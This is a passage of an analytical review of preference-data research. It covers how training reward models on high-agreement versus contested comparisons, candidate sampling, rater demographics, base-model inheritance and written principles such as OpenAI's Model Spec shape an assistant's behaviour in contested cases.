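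## What training on high-agreement comparisons leaves out

Near-unanimous judgments can fail to determine which of several good answers is best, so a reward model trained only on such judgments has to rank those answers on some other basis. Several studies have come close to testing what happens then by training models on the comparisons with the most agreement and measuring the results on a wider range of comparisons. But their panels are too small to identify the comparisons that 95% of people would decide the same way.

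### An early test on Reddit summaries

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries on which two labelers agree about 72% of the time. A few of its pairs have many votes. In one pair, both summaries contained nearly the same question about a road trip, and the votes split 11–11. In another, all 22 votes went to the summary that described the writer as dating a man who had separated from his wife but still lived with her. The other summary left out the separation and garbled a sentence about the writer's friends.

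The researchers built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One contained the comparisons with the highest agreement, one contained those with the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the original data, and one was chosen at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen comparisons. The model whose training set matched the original spread learned fastest and was the most accurate. The model trained on the lowest-agreement comparisons was clearly the worst, while the one trained on the highest-agreement comparisons did fairly well.

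They then checked the reward models against SummEval, a dataset in which experts rated summaries of news articles on four qualities. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and the experts' ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
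| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.75 means the model and the experts put 87.5% of pairs in the same order, and 0.35 means 67.5%. The highest-agreement model was therefore much better than the spread model at recognizing summaries that were factually consistent with the article, but worse at recognizing ones that were well organized or covered the important points. The lowest-agreement model came last on every quality, although earlier in training it was ahead of the spread model on factual consistency.

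Finally, Gooding and Mansoor used each reward model to train a small summarizer. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. The spread set gave the best scores, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. With the highest-agreement set, the scores for shared word pairs (ROUGE-2) and for the longest shared sequence of words (ROUGE-L) did not improve.

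### What easy comparisons teach

Gooding and Mansoor explain these results by the difference in quality between the two answers. Raters agree when one answer is much better, so a model trained on such pairs may learn only superficial signs of quality. Their example is judging imitations of the Mona Lisa, which is easy when one copy is plainly worse and hard when both are good. They suggest that developers generate the easy pairs automatically and use human raters for the close ones.

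The results only partly fit this explanation. Gooding and Mansoor list bad grammar as easy to label and say human labels are especially useful for factual correctness. Yet the highest-agreement model scored best of the four on factual consistency and about the same as the spread model on fluency. Raters may agree when a summary contains a clear fault, including a false statement, but disagree about which points a sound summary should include and in what order. That would explain the weak scores on relevance and coherence, though the experiment did not test this.

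Some of the pattern in the table may also be due to chance. The random set had a mix of agreement close to that of the spread set, as the researchers acknowledge, but the model trained on it had a correlation of 0.69 with factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the spread model. This difference is almost as large as the one between the highest-agreement and spread models. Averaged over the four qualities, the random model scored 0.63 and the other two both scored 0.57. It seems safe to conclude that a mixed set was at least as useful as a high-agreement set of the same size, but not that models learn one quality from high-agreement comparisons and another from low-agreement ones.

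ROUGE had even weaker correlations in the same SummEval data. ROUGE-2 had a correlation of 0.16 with coherence and 0.29 with relevance, while ROUGE-L had correlations of 0.07 and 0.24. A summarizer could write more coherent and relevant summaries without getting a higher ROUGE score.

The study also covers a single task, small training sets and old models. A newer model starts with far more knowledge about what makes a good summary, so it might learn more from the same easy pairs. Few TL;DR pairs have repeat votes, and the four sets may have overlapped, which would make the differences between them look smaller than they are.

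### Newer tests of agreed-only training

*RA-DPO* (2026) comes closer to a dispute about values because it deals with detecting sexism, and people disagree about what counts as sexist. Six people voted on each item. The researchers trained models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. One training set contained only items with 6–0 votes. Another was chosen at random, and about 12% of its items had 3–3 votes. Training on either set worked about equally well.

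The researchers tested how much clean labels mattered by replacing each label with the vote of one randomly chosen rater. This flipped 17% of the labels in the random set and none in the unanimous set. Performance after training on the random set fell by only 1.7 percentage points with a Llama model and 0.4 with a Qwen model, and any remaining difference from the unanimous set could easily have been due to chance.

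With Llama, a small set selected from one end of the unanimous pairs did 3.3 points worse than a random draw from the whole pool. A random draw from that same end did 3.0 points worse, so the problem was probably the lack of variety, not the selection rule. The researchers also trained on 665 pairs that all had 3–3 votes. The model learned nothing about which answer to prefer, and its training loss ended at 0.693, or ln 2, the loss of a model that gives each answer a 50% chance.

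Other studies select pairs by how far apart the two answers score, and people tend to agree more when the gap is larger. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scored answers against a checklist and trained on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. When the researchers kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences, performance fell sharply on two instruction-following tests. They concluded that some harder pairs help, though the smaller training set could explain part of the fall.

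*Users as Annotators* (2025) also found that filtering out votes from inattentive users worked best at an intermediate strictness. A strict filter can leave too little data to train on, and the paper cites earlier evidence that very large differences between answers can also hinder DPO.

Some evidence favors high-agreement data over mixed data. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) kept only examples on which several evaluators agreed, which improved general instruction-following models. The result for Llama was mixed, and the paper rejects the claim that less data is always better. *R3* (2025) did nearly the opposite. Its developers started with about 14,000 examples and removed some 10,000 that a small model had scored correctly five times out of five, reasoning that such easy examples teach little.

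### The toxicity study

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a much larger downside to training on consensus alone. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity and four other qualities on a five-point scale, so each of the 1,761 responses had about three raters.

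The researchers then prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on each version. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs. The table shows the average change in these scores from before the training.

| Ratings used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
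| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full consensus | −0.039 |

Keeping all ratings in the training data reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full consensus. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that filtering it out makes training less effective.

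The consensus result is hard to interpret because the training sets differed so much in size. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of responses, leaving roughly 260 with full consensus, while the largest set had 5,475 ratings. None of the five versions was a random sample of the same small size, so the poor result could come from having too few examples. Full consensus was also an odd standard here, because two raters who gave a response 4 and 5 for toxicity counted as disagreeing even though both thought it toxic.

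The averaged ratings are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. Averaging leaves one label per response, as majority voting does, but it worked nearly as well as keeping every rating. If two raters give a response 1 and a third gives it 5, the majority rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2, so the average partly reflects the third rater's dissent. Some of averaging's advantage over majority voting may still come from a larger dataset, because three raters can give three different scores, and responses without a majority may have been dropped from the majority set.

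Lower toxicity is also only one measure of success. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, so a low toxicity score from GPT-4o-mini does not show that both groups would accept how a model handles the disputed cases.

### When a filter removes mistakes

Some filters improve reward models because they remove bad labels, whether or not they also remove real disagreement. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of labels with the help of search engines and other tools. Language models then labeled more pairs, using similar checked pairs as examples. For the largest part of the data, the researchers relied on agreement between models. One filter kept a pair if its original label matched the prediction of a reward model trained on the checked labels, and also matched either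 the language models' judgment or the prediction of the researchers' best current reward model.

In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, but adding filtered pairs did. The final model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8.

When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average rose to 88.6. Reversing the labels of evenly contested pairs would not have raised the average, so many of the original labels must have been wrong by the standard of the benchmarks. The filtered data was not especially easy, since in the first stage the researchers looked for pairs that resembled the ones their reward model got wrong.

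Agreement between models is only a rough guide to agreement between people. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to judge corrections of grammatical errors, using only pairs on which three language models agreed. Four people judged 50 pairs that passed this filter and 50 that failed. At least three of the four chose the same answer on 62% of the pairs that passed and 38% of those that failed. The filter favored pairs that people agree on, but more than a third of the sampled pairs it kept lacked even a three-to-one majority.

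Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried to separate mistakes from differences of opinion. They compared the human labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset with the rankings of eight reward models. All eight rankings matched the label on 37% of pairs, and none did on 7%. Three new annotators then judged a sample. When the annotators also disagreed with a label that none of the models matched, the researchers traced 64% of the cases to labeling mistakes. When the annotators disagreed with each other, mistakes explained only 2% of the cases, and nearly all the rest came from subjective questions or from different criteria and thresholds.

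Yeh and colleagues reversed the labels that every model rejected and kept most of the pairs that seemed subjective. They also removed a group of pairs about harmful requests in which both answers were often bad. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged the resulting model at least as good as one trained on the original data. Deleting the pairs with little or no agreement worked less well.

Deleting pairs can also hide that several answers are acceptable. Chua and colleagues argue that the way developers combine votes determines which interpretations a model can learn from. Suppose raters split over whether Malaysia became independent in 1957 or 1963. A model trained on the majority label learns one date, and if developers drop the pair, it learns neither and they lose the evidence that both answers have a reasonable basis.

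### How reward models use contested votes

Keeping contested comparisons helps only if the reward model can use them. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer2 and MultiPref and measured how strongly they favored one answer over the other in 500 new comparisons from each dataset. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's five-point helpfulness scores, scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed on a preference. The gap was 1.22 points when their preferences diverged and 1.34 when at least two raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Disagreement was therefore associated with a slightly smaller gap, but the sharpest disagreement did not narrow it further.

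Training a Bradley–Terry model on individual votes instead of majority labels made it less confident overall. The probability it assigned to its preferred answer fell from 79% to 67% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and from 66% to 58% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a distribution. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a clear preference. Training adjusts the means and spreads until the probabilities of these outcomes match the raters' votes.

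Suppose two answers have the same mean. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts only 26% ties, with 16% of raters clearly preferring each answer. An ordinary reward model would give the answers equal scores in both cases, so it could not distinguish raters who are indifferent from raters who disagree with each other.

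This model was better than the Bradley–Terry models at identifying strongly contested MultiPref pairs, but its score of 0.615, where 0.5 is chance, is far too low for it to replace a panel of raters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a model to remove contested pairs or treat them separately, but they did not train a language model this way.

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues developed, uses agreement to decide how far apart two answers' scores should be. Suppose all four raters agree on one comparison and three of four agree on another. Let s₁ and s₂ be the differences between the preferred and the rejected answer's scores in the two comparisons. The training algorithm tries to put s₁ above s₂ and both above zero, by making this probability as large as possible:

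P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The probability is 0.49 if s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, but 0.22 if the two values are swapped. Bradley–Terry training on majority labels would treat the two cases the same, because it multiplies the same two probabilities in either order. With only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

On MultiPref, ranking comparisons by agreement raised the reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. The model trained this way matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking the comparisons at random did not produce this improvement, so the vote shares must have contained useful information. Raters' statements about how strongly they felt raised the score by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and their response times did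 not help.

ResponseRank treats a divided vote as a sign of a weak preference. This is reasonable when most people barely care which answer they get, but misleading when three people firmly want one answer and a fourth firmly wants the other. In that case, the method shrinks the difference between the answers without recording that anyone objects. Kaufmann and colleagues did not compare the method with dropping contested pairs, and they have not yet tested it in large-scale language model training.

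*RE-PO* (2025) focuses on raters instead of comparisons, estimating how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 raters is and weighting their votes accordingly. This raised a Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Such a method may classify a rater with unusual but sincere tastes as unreliable, so it could improve benchmark scores while giving minority preferences less weight.

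### From easy cases to hard ones

Training only on agreed comparisons might still be enough, because models often do well on hard cases after learning from easy ones. A model that learns to add short numbers may also be able to add long ones, because the same rule applies to both. It may also have learned the rule in earlier training and need only a few examples to start using it. The highest-agreement model in Gooding and Mansoor's study did fairly well on a mixed set of comparisons, and the unanimous set in *RA-DPO* worked as well as a random one.

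This argument also applies to contested comparisons that have a right answer. In one HelpSteer2 pair, raters split over an answer that wrongly recommended the Sieve of Eratosthenes for finding a generator. A reward model could learn from easy pairs that correct answers are better, then use its knowledge of mathematics to reject the answer whose error some raters had missed. In such cases, agreed comparisons could guide a model better than the contested votes. But errors played a part in fewer than a quarter of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined.

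Most of the other disagreements involve a trade-off. Suppose people differ only in how many extra words they will read to learn one more useful fact. The most impatient 5% will read fewer than 10, and the most patient 5% will read more than 200. Nearly everyone prefers the longer answer if the fact adds five words and the shorter one if it adds 300. A reward model with any limit between 10 and 200 words fits every near-unanimous comparison. But in every contested comparison, the fact adds between 10 and 200 words, so the model's limit determines which answer wins. More near-unanimous comparisons of the same kind would not narrow that range.

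Training may still produce a limit near the middle, perhaps 45 words, because a limit close to either end would leave only a small score difference in some agreed comparisons. With a median of 40, the model's choice would then match the majority's on nearly every contested pair. This may be one reason models trained on easy comparisons do well on mixed tests.

The same near-unanimous comparisons would also fit a median of 15 words. The model would still have a limit of about 45, but it would now go against the majority's preference whenever a fact takes between 15 and 45 words. The developer could detect this difference only from the contested votes. Even if the developer guessed the majority's preference correctly, they would still not know whether the majority should decide.

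Conflicts of values are harder still, because there may be no independent way to check the model's conclusion. A developer can check a long sum with a calculator. But suppose a model learns from agreed cases that cruelty is bad, then has to decide whether to explain leash corrections to a dog owner. The votes left out of training are evidence of what people think, but no calculation shows which votes are right. The model could apply a widely shared principle and still be using only one of several reasonable versions of it.

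Standard evaluations are poorly suited to showing what this training leaves out. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs of responses from MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 73.8% of the pairs where their preferences diverged. A test that relies on such a judge rewards a model for producing the kind of response the judge picks, even when people disagree about which response is better.

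A better experiment would train several reward models, each starting from a different language model, on the same near-unanimous comparisons, and then compare their rankings of contested pairs with the votes of large panels. If the near-unanimous comparisons determine how contested pairs are ranked, the reward models should all rank them the same way. If their rankings match for mathematical errors but differ for refusals, training on near-unanimous comparisons has generalized to contested cases of mathematical error but not to contested refusals.

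## What decides contested cases when developers do not

When people disagree about which answer is best, the model still has to give one. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the developer doesn't choose between the two, the reply depends on what the model learned earlier, which candidate answers the raters saw and who the raters were.

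When two replies get the same score, the starting model determines how often each appears relative to the other after training. Training multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr), where r is its score, so the ratio between the probabilities of two equally scored replies doesn't change. If a secular and a religious reply score the same and the starting model writes the secular one nine times as often, the trained model will too, however strongly training favors high scores.

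Scores are rarely exactly equal, though, and a small accidental difference can greatly change how often the model gives each reply. If the reward model happens to score the secular reply half a point higher and β is 5, the ratio of secular to religious replies rises from 9 to about 110. The religious reply then falls from one in ten to fewer than one in 100, even if no rater compared the two.

### A survey of people and models

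To find out how well models' default answers match what people want, Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for productivity tips or help with stage fright. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked one of four answers to each. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta, wrote all four. One was its default answer, and it wrote the other three with instructions to express different values. Two of those three took opposite sides and one was balanced.

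Most of the prompts concerned one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy, diversity and participation. A traditional or survival answer counted as 0, a balanced answer as 0.5, and a secular or self-expression answer as 1. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average over their choices.

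The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular or self-expressive than the balanced one. On the answers written for the survey, its judgments matched the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time.

In every country, people's scores centered near the balanced point and spread widely in all directions. The models' English answers almost all fell in the corner for secular and self-expression values, and matched only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers counted a person as a match if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. These people's choices leaned the same way as the models', but they would not necessarily be satisfied with a model's answer.

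Zhang and colleagues also left every choice of the default Llama answer out of their main analysis, because the default usually expressed secular or self-expression values, so many participants had two answers of that kind to choose from. The default was the most popular option in at least three of the countries. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% for random choice. When the researchers included the default, people's scores shifted toward self-expression but stayed balanced between traditional and secular values. Including it would probably have raised the 41%.

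Leaving out the default also makes individual scores noisy. An American participant saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, or seven on each if they were equally common. Without the default choices, fewer than three answers remain per dimension. If everyone chose at random among the other three answers, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the variation between people is therefore chance, but chance alone would not explain why the models are so far from the human average.

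The models' values also changed with the language. Their answers were somewhat more varied in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. For example, when asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasized inclusivity and civic engagement in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

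### The answers that raters never see

Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times, so the model's defaults also limit what raters can choose. GPT-4o's four ordinary replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Even if every rater picked the same reply, developers would not learn whether the raters would have preferred one that told the user to get back to work.

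Zhang and colleagues measured how often a set of four candidates included at least one answer expressing a given value. With ordinary sampling, the average across models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values", without naming any of the values, these averages rose to 60% and 53%.

If every prompt were equally likely to produce a traditional answer, matching the 60% coverage would take about 23 ordinary samples per prompt. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably help either, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

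The researchers next tested how this affects later training. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, with three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers that one Llama model wrote when asked for diversity. A GPT-4o judge stood in for raters who consistently favored a particular value. They trained a small Llama model with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and then with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how often the judge found that the model expressed the favored value more strongly after training than before, where 50% means no change.

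| Value favored in training | One model, ordinary samples | 21 models, ordinary samples | One model asked for diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

With ordinary samples from one model, even a judge that always favored traditional answers could not make the trained model more traditional. Sampling from 21 models helped only a little, because their answers expressed similar values. Across four training methods and two model sizes, diverse candidate answers gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was teaching survival values to the smaller model through examples in the prompt.

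The same judge chose the preferred answers and graded the trained models, so the experiment shows whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, not whether people would see the same change. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge testing diverse sampling on only these two dimensions. Still, the result shows that the models could express the other values but did not do so by default.

### Who the raters are

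Even when the candidate responses are diverse, the outcome depends on who judges them. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset had 115 raters, but 28 of them made most of the comparisons. In Ali and colleagues' study of chatbot responses about gender, conservative participants rated responses 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

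Practical problems can keep a developer from recruiting a representative group. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues aimed to recruit raters who matched the people who use generative AI in each country. But people over 55 had trouble with the rating software, and some needed help by video call. The instructions were in English, which may have kept out people with less education. In the final Indian sample, 69% of raters were men, 74% were under 35 and only 4% were 55 or older. The researchers also built smaller samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance them by education.

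Raters may also reinforce what a model already does. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), people tend to favor answers that already have a high probability under the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. If so, collecting more ratings would give a more precise measure of the preference for conventional answers but would not remove it. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on example answers can make a model's output either more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

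### What reward models inherit

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it can inherit values before it is trained on any comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models, built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", and Gemma-based models to words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models showed the same difference, even before any fine-tuning.

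The ten reward models had different training data, so the researchers also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In separate runs on another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed the difference.

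Training on more data did not always remove the differences between reward models. One built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, favored communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000, although that team's method was designed to preserve more of the original language model.

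These results come from one-word answers. The controlled experiments used small models, tested only two kinds of value, and relied on ordinary comparisons rather than near-unanimous ones. But they show that reward models trained on the same comparisons can end up with different values. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly found that reward models slightly favor answers written by their own base model, regardless of their training data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model had a more persistent effect on how models trade off values than the feedback dataset or the training method did.

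If a developer builds the reward model and the assistant from the same base model, the base model's leanings affect both how often the assistant initially writes each answer and how highly the reward model scores it.

### Values from example answers

Developers can also set a model's values by accident when they teach it to follow instructions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the answers that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models gave during training to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

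Supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect, and it depended on the examples. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly changed neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These shifts matched the examples, since about 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Yet developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

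Training on standard preference data afterward changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the comparisons, in which the chosen and rejected answers mostly differed in style and took nearly the same position. Two of the three training methods did raise support for action on climate change, by 20 and 27 points, so their description of the drift as "minimal" doesn't quite fit every topic. But if both answers in a pair express the same values, the rater's choice gives little information about which values the model should have.

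The researchers then made pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was always preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method used for InstructGPT, left that support unchanged, probably because of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. How much a clear set of labels changes a model's position therefore depends on the algorithm and its settings.

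Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports similar evidence from a much larger model family. Researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and the resulting models closely resembled the finished products on tests of refusals, cheating and difficult dilemmas. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models. A follow-up, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often works poorly, so developers may not be able to undo an inherited default by filtering alone.

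Some defaults have a specific origin. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its training data. Presumably no one decided that the model should have this habit.

### Deeper values and surface features

Comparisons that people agree on often have more than one possible explanation. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that the patient wants clear explanations or a family doctor. Both conclusions fit every past choice, but they lead to different advice when the only specialist available explains things well.

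*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) built a test from this kind of ambiguity. The test paired moral values, such as avoiding harm or being fair, with surface features, such as formal or informal language. A model saw 5 to 40 choices in which a user always preferred, for instance, the harmless and formal option to the fair and informal one. It then had to predict whether the user would choose a harmless but informal option or a fair but formal one.

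Nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, followed the moral value 30% of the time on average and the surface feature 70%. Showing them more examples made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the first figure to 25%, and telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 33%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. The models could usually match options to values when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have trouble working out which value explains a set of choices.

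The examples support both explanations equally well, so the 30% is not an error rate. A user who always picks formal answers may really care about formality. Human participants predicted 91% of choices correctly, but their task differed from the models' because they first learned which value the user preferred. The researchers also put the examples in a prompt instead of training the models on them, so the result may not apply to reward models or newer systems.

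Near-unanimous judgments could mislead a developer. If nearly everyone prefers the careful answer in a set of medical comparisons, and the careful answers are all formal, a model may learn to favor formality. To prevent this, the developer would need pairs in which the careful answer is informal and the careless one is formal, and people would probably agree on many of those too. Some apparent gaps in what human judgments determine therefore come from a poor choice of comparisons, not from a limit to human agreement.

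Earlier training can also determine which explanation a model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one set by affordability and the other by loyalty to America. They then fine-tuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model came to favor affordable things more generally, and the second came to favor American things.

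### Bias or knowledge

On one view, these inherited defaults are a bias nobody chose. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that the most common patterns in training data reflect historical and cultural structures, and that models amplify them. The differences between Llama and Gemma fit this view. So does the effect of WildChat and Alpaca on answers about immigration, since a developer's choice of training dataset has no obvious bearing on the merits of a country's immigration policy.

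Another view is that a pretrained model has absorbed a great deal of what people know and uses it to fill gaps sensibly. A model trained on thousands of medical texts may ask for a child's weight before suggesting a dose of paracetamol, even if no rater ever compared such an answer with another. The popularity of the default Llama answer supports this view. Americans chose it more often than they chose, in total, the three answers written to express particular values, and even in India people chose it well above the rate expected by chance. But people may have liked it because it was clear or natural, so its popularity doesn't show that they endorsed its values.

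Both views can be true of the same model. Knowledge helps most with disagreements about facts. A model may have learned what religious and secular people each find comforting, but this does not determine which reply it should give a stranger.

Agreement between models would not settle the question either. The 21 models in the survey leaned the same way, which could reflect a broad body of human knowledge or the same overrepresented sources. Disagreement is more informative. If two base models receive identical training and still handle a case the developers left open differently, at least part of the result is arbitrary. An arbitrary result can still be harmless. For example, "love" and "freedom" are both reasonable answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, and a user loses little by getting one instead of the other.

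Changing things that should not matter would give better evidence. If a model gives the same user different advice on the same facts because the developer switched base models, the default probably does not depend on anything relevant. A change of language is harder to interpret, since a model might be adapting to local preferences. Zhang and colleagues found similar spreads of values in all five countries, which gives little support to that explanation for the shift in Hindi. However, some of the Indian participants read the survey in English.

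Researchers could also test whether people come to accept the default once they know more. They could show participants two answers to a contested question, record their choices, then provide the relevant facts and ask again. If people who first disagreed moved toward the model's default, it probably reflected knowledge they had lacked. If they understood the facts and still split along religious or political lines, the default would favor one side. Someone other than the model's developer would need to choose the facts, because a one-sided briefing could also move people toward the default.

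In the case of the grieving user, the most useful participants would be religious people who saw both replies. If most of them found the secular reply perfectly acceptable, it would be a reasonable default even though many would have preferred the religious one. If they found it cold, its popularity with everyone else would do little to help them.

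## Deciding contested cases by written principles

A developer can write down how the assistant should handle contested cases rather than leave them to the starting model or a small group of raters. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does it in a constitution for Claude, its family of models. Both documents cover many questions on which people disagree.

### How a document becomes training data

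A rule has no effect until developers build it into a model's training or its instructions. Suppose a document contains the rule "Don't assume that users are religious or secular unless they have given some sign of it." The developer collects prompts that the rule covers, such as the message from the user struggling with a loss, and samples several replies to each one. A language model is then given the rule and picks the reply to each prompt that follows it best. Its choices have the same form as a rater's votes, so the developer can use them to train a reward model in the usual way. The developer can also have a model write replies that follow the rule and train the assistant to imitate them.

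Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* reports that the company uses the constitution at several stages of training. This practice grew out of Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used since 2023. Claude now also uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data.

Written reasons can determine how a model generalizes when its training examples leave this open. In an experiment on cheese preferences by Li, Wichers and colleagues, two models trained on identical conversations generalized differently because earlier training documents had given them different reasons for the same preferences.

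Principles can also settle questions that votes on separate pairs cannot. A panel might approve of a persuasive essay for one political party and reject an equally persuasive essay for its rival. Neither vote alone reveals the inconsistency, but a rule about political essays in general applies equally to both parties. Raters also see only one conversation at a time. They may reasonably judge that a campaign message tailored to one voter is harmless, while a developer has to consider what would happen if a model wrote ten million of them.

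Near-unanimous judgments sometimes allow a range of limits, such as anywhere from 10 to 200 extra words for one more useful fact. A document can set the limit at 40, but its writers still need a reason to choose 40.

### Rules about who decides

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which no one can override in a conversation, mostly prohibit things, such as helping someone build a bomb. System rules, which only OpenAI can change, rank next, followed by instructions from developers who build products on the model, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank last, and context alone can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly allows swearing.

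OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which a user can change only by explicit request. Someone who asks whether a universal basic income would help the economy should therefore get an objective answer, but can ask for the case in favor instead. The length of an answer about necklaces is a matter of style, so it can depend on hints in the conversation. On many contested questions, the document specifies who may choose the answer without prescribing one.

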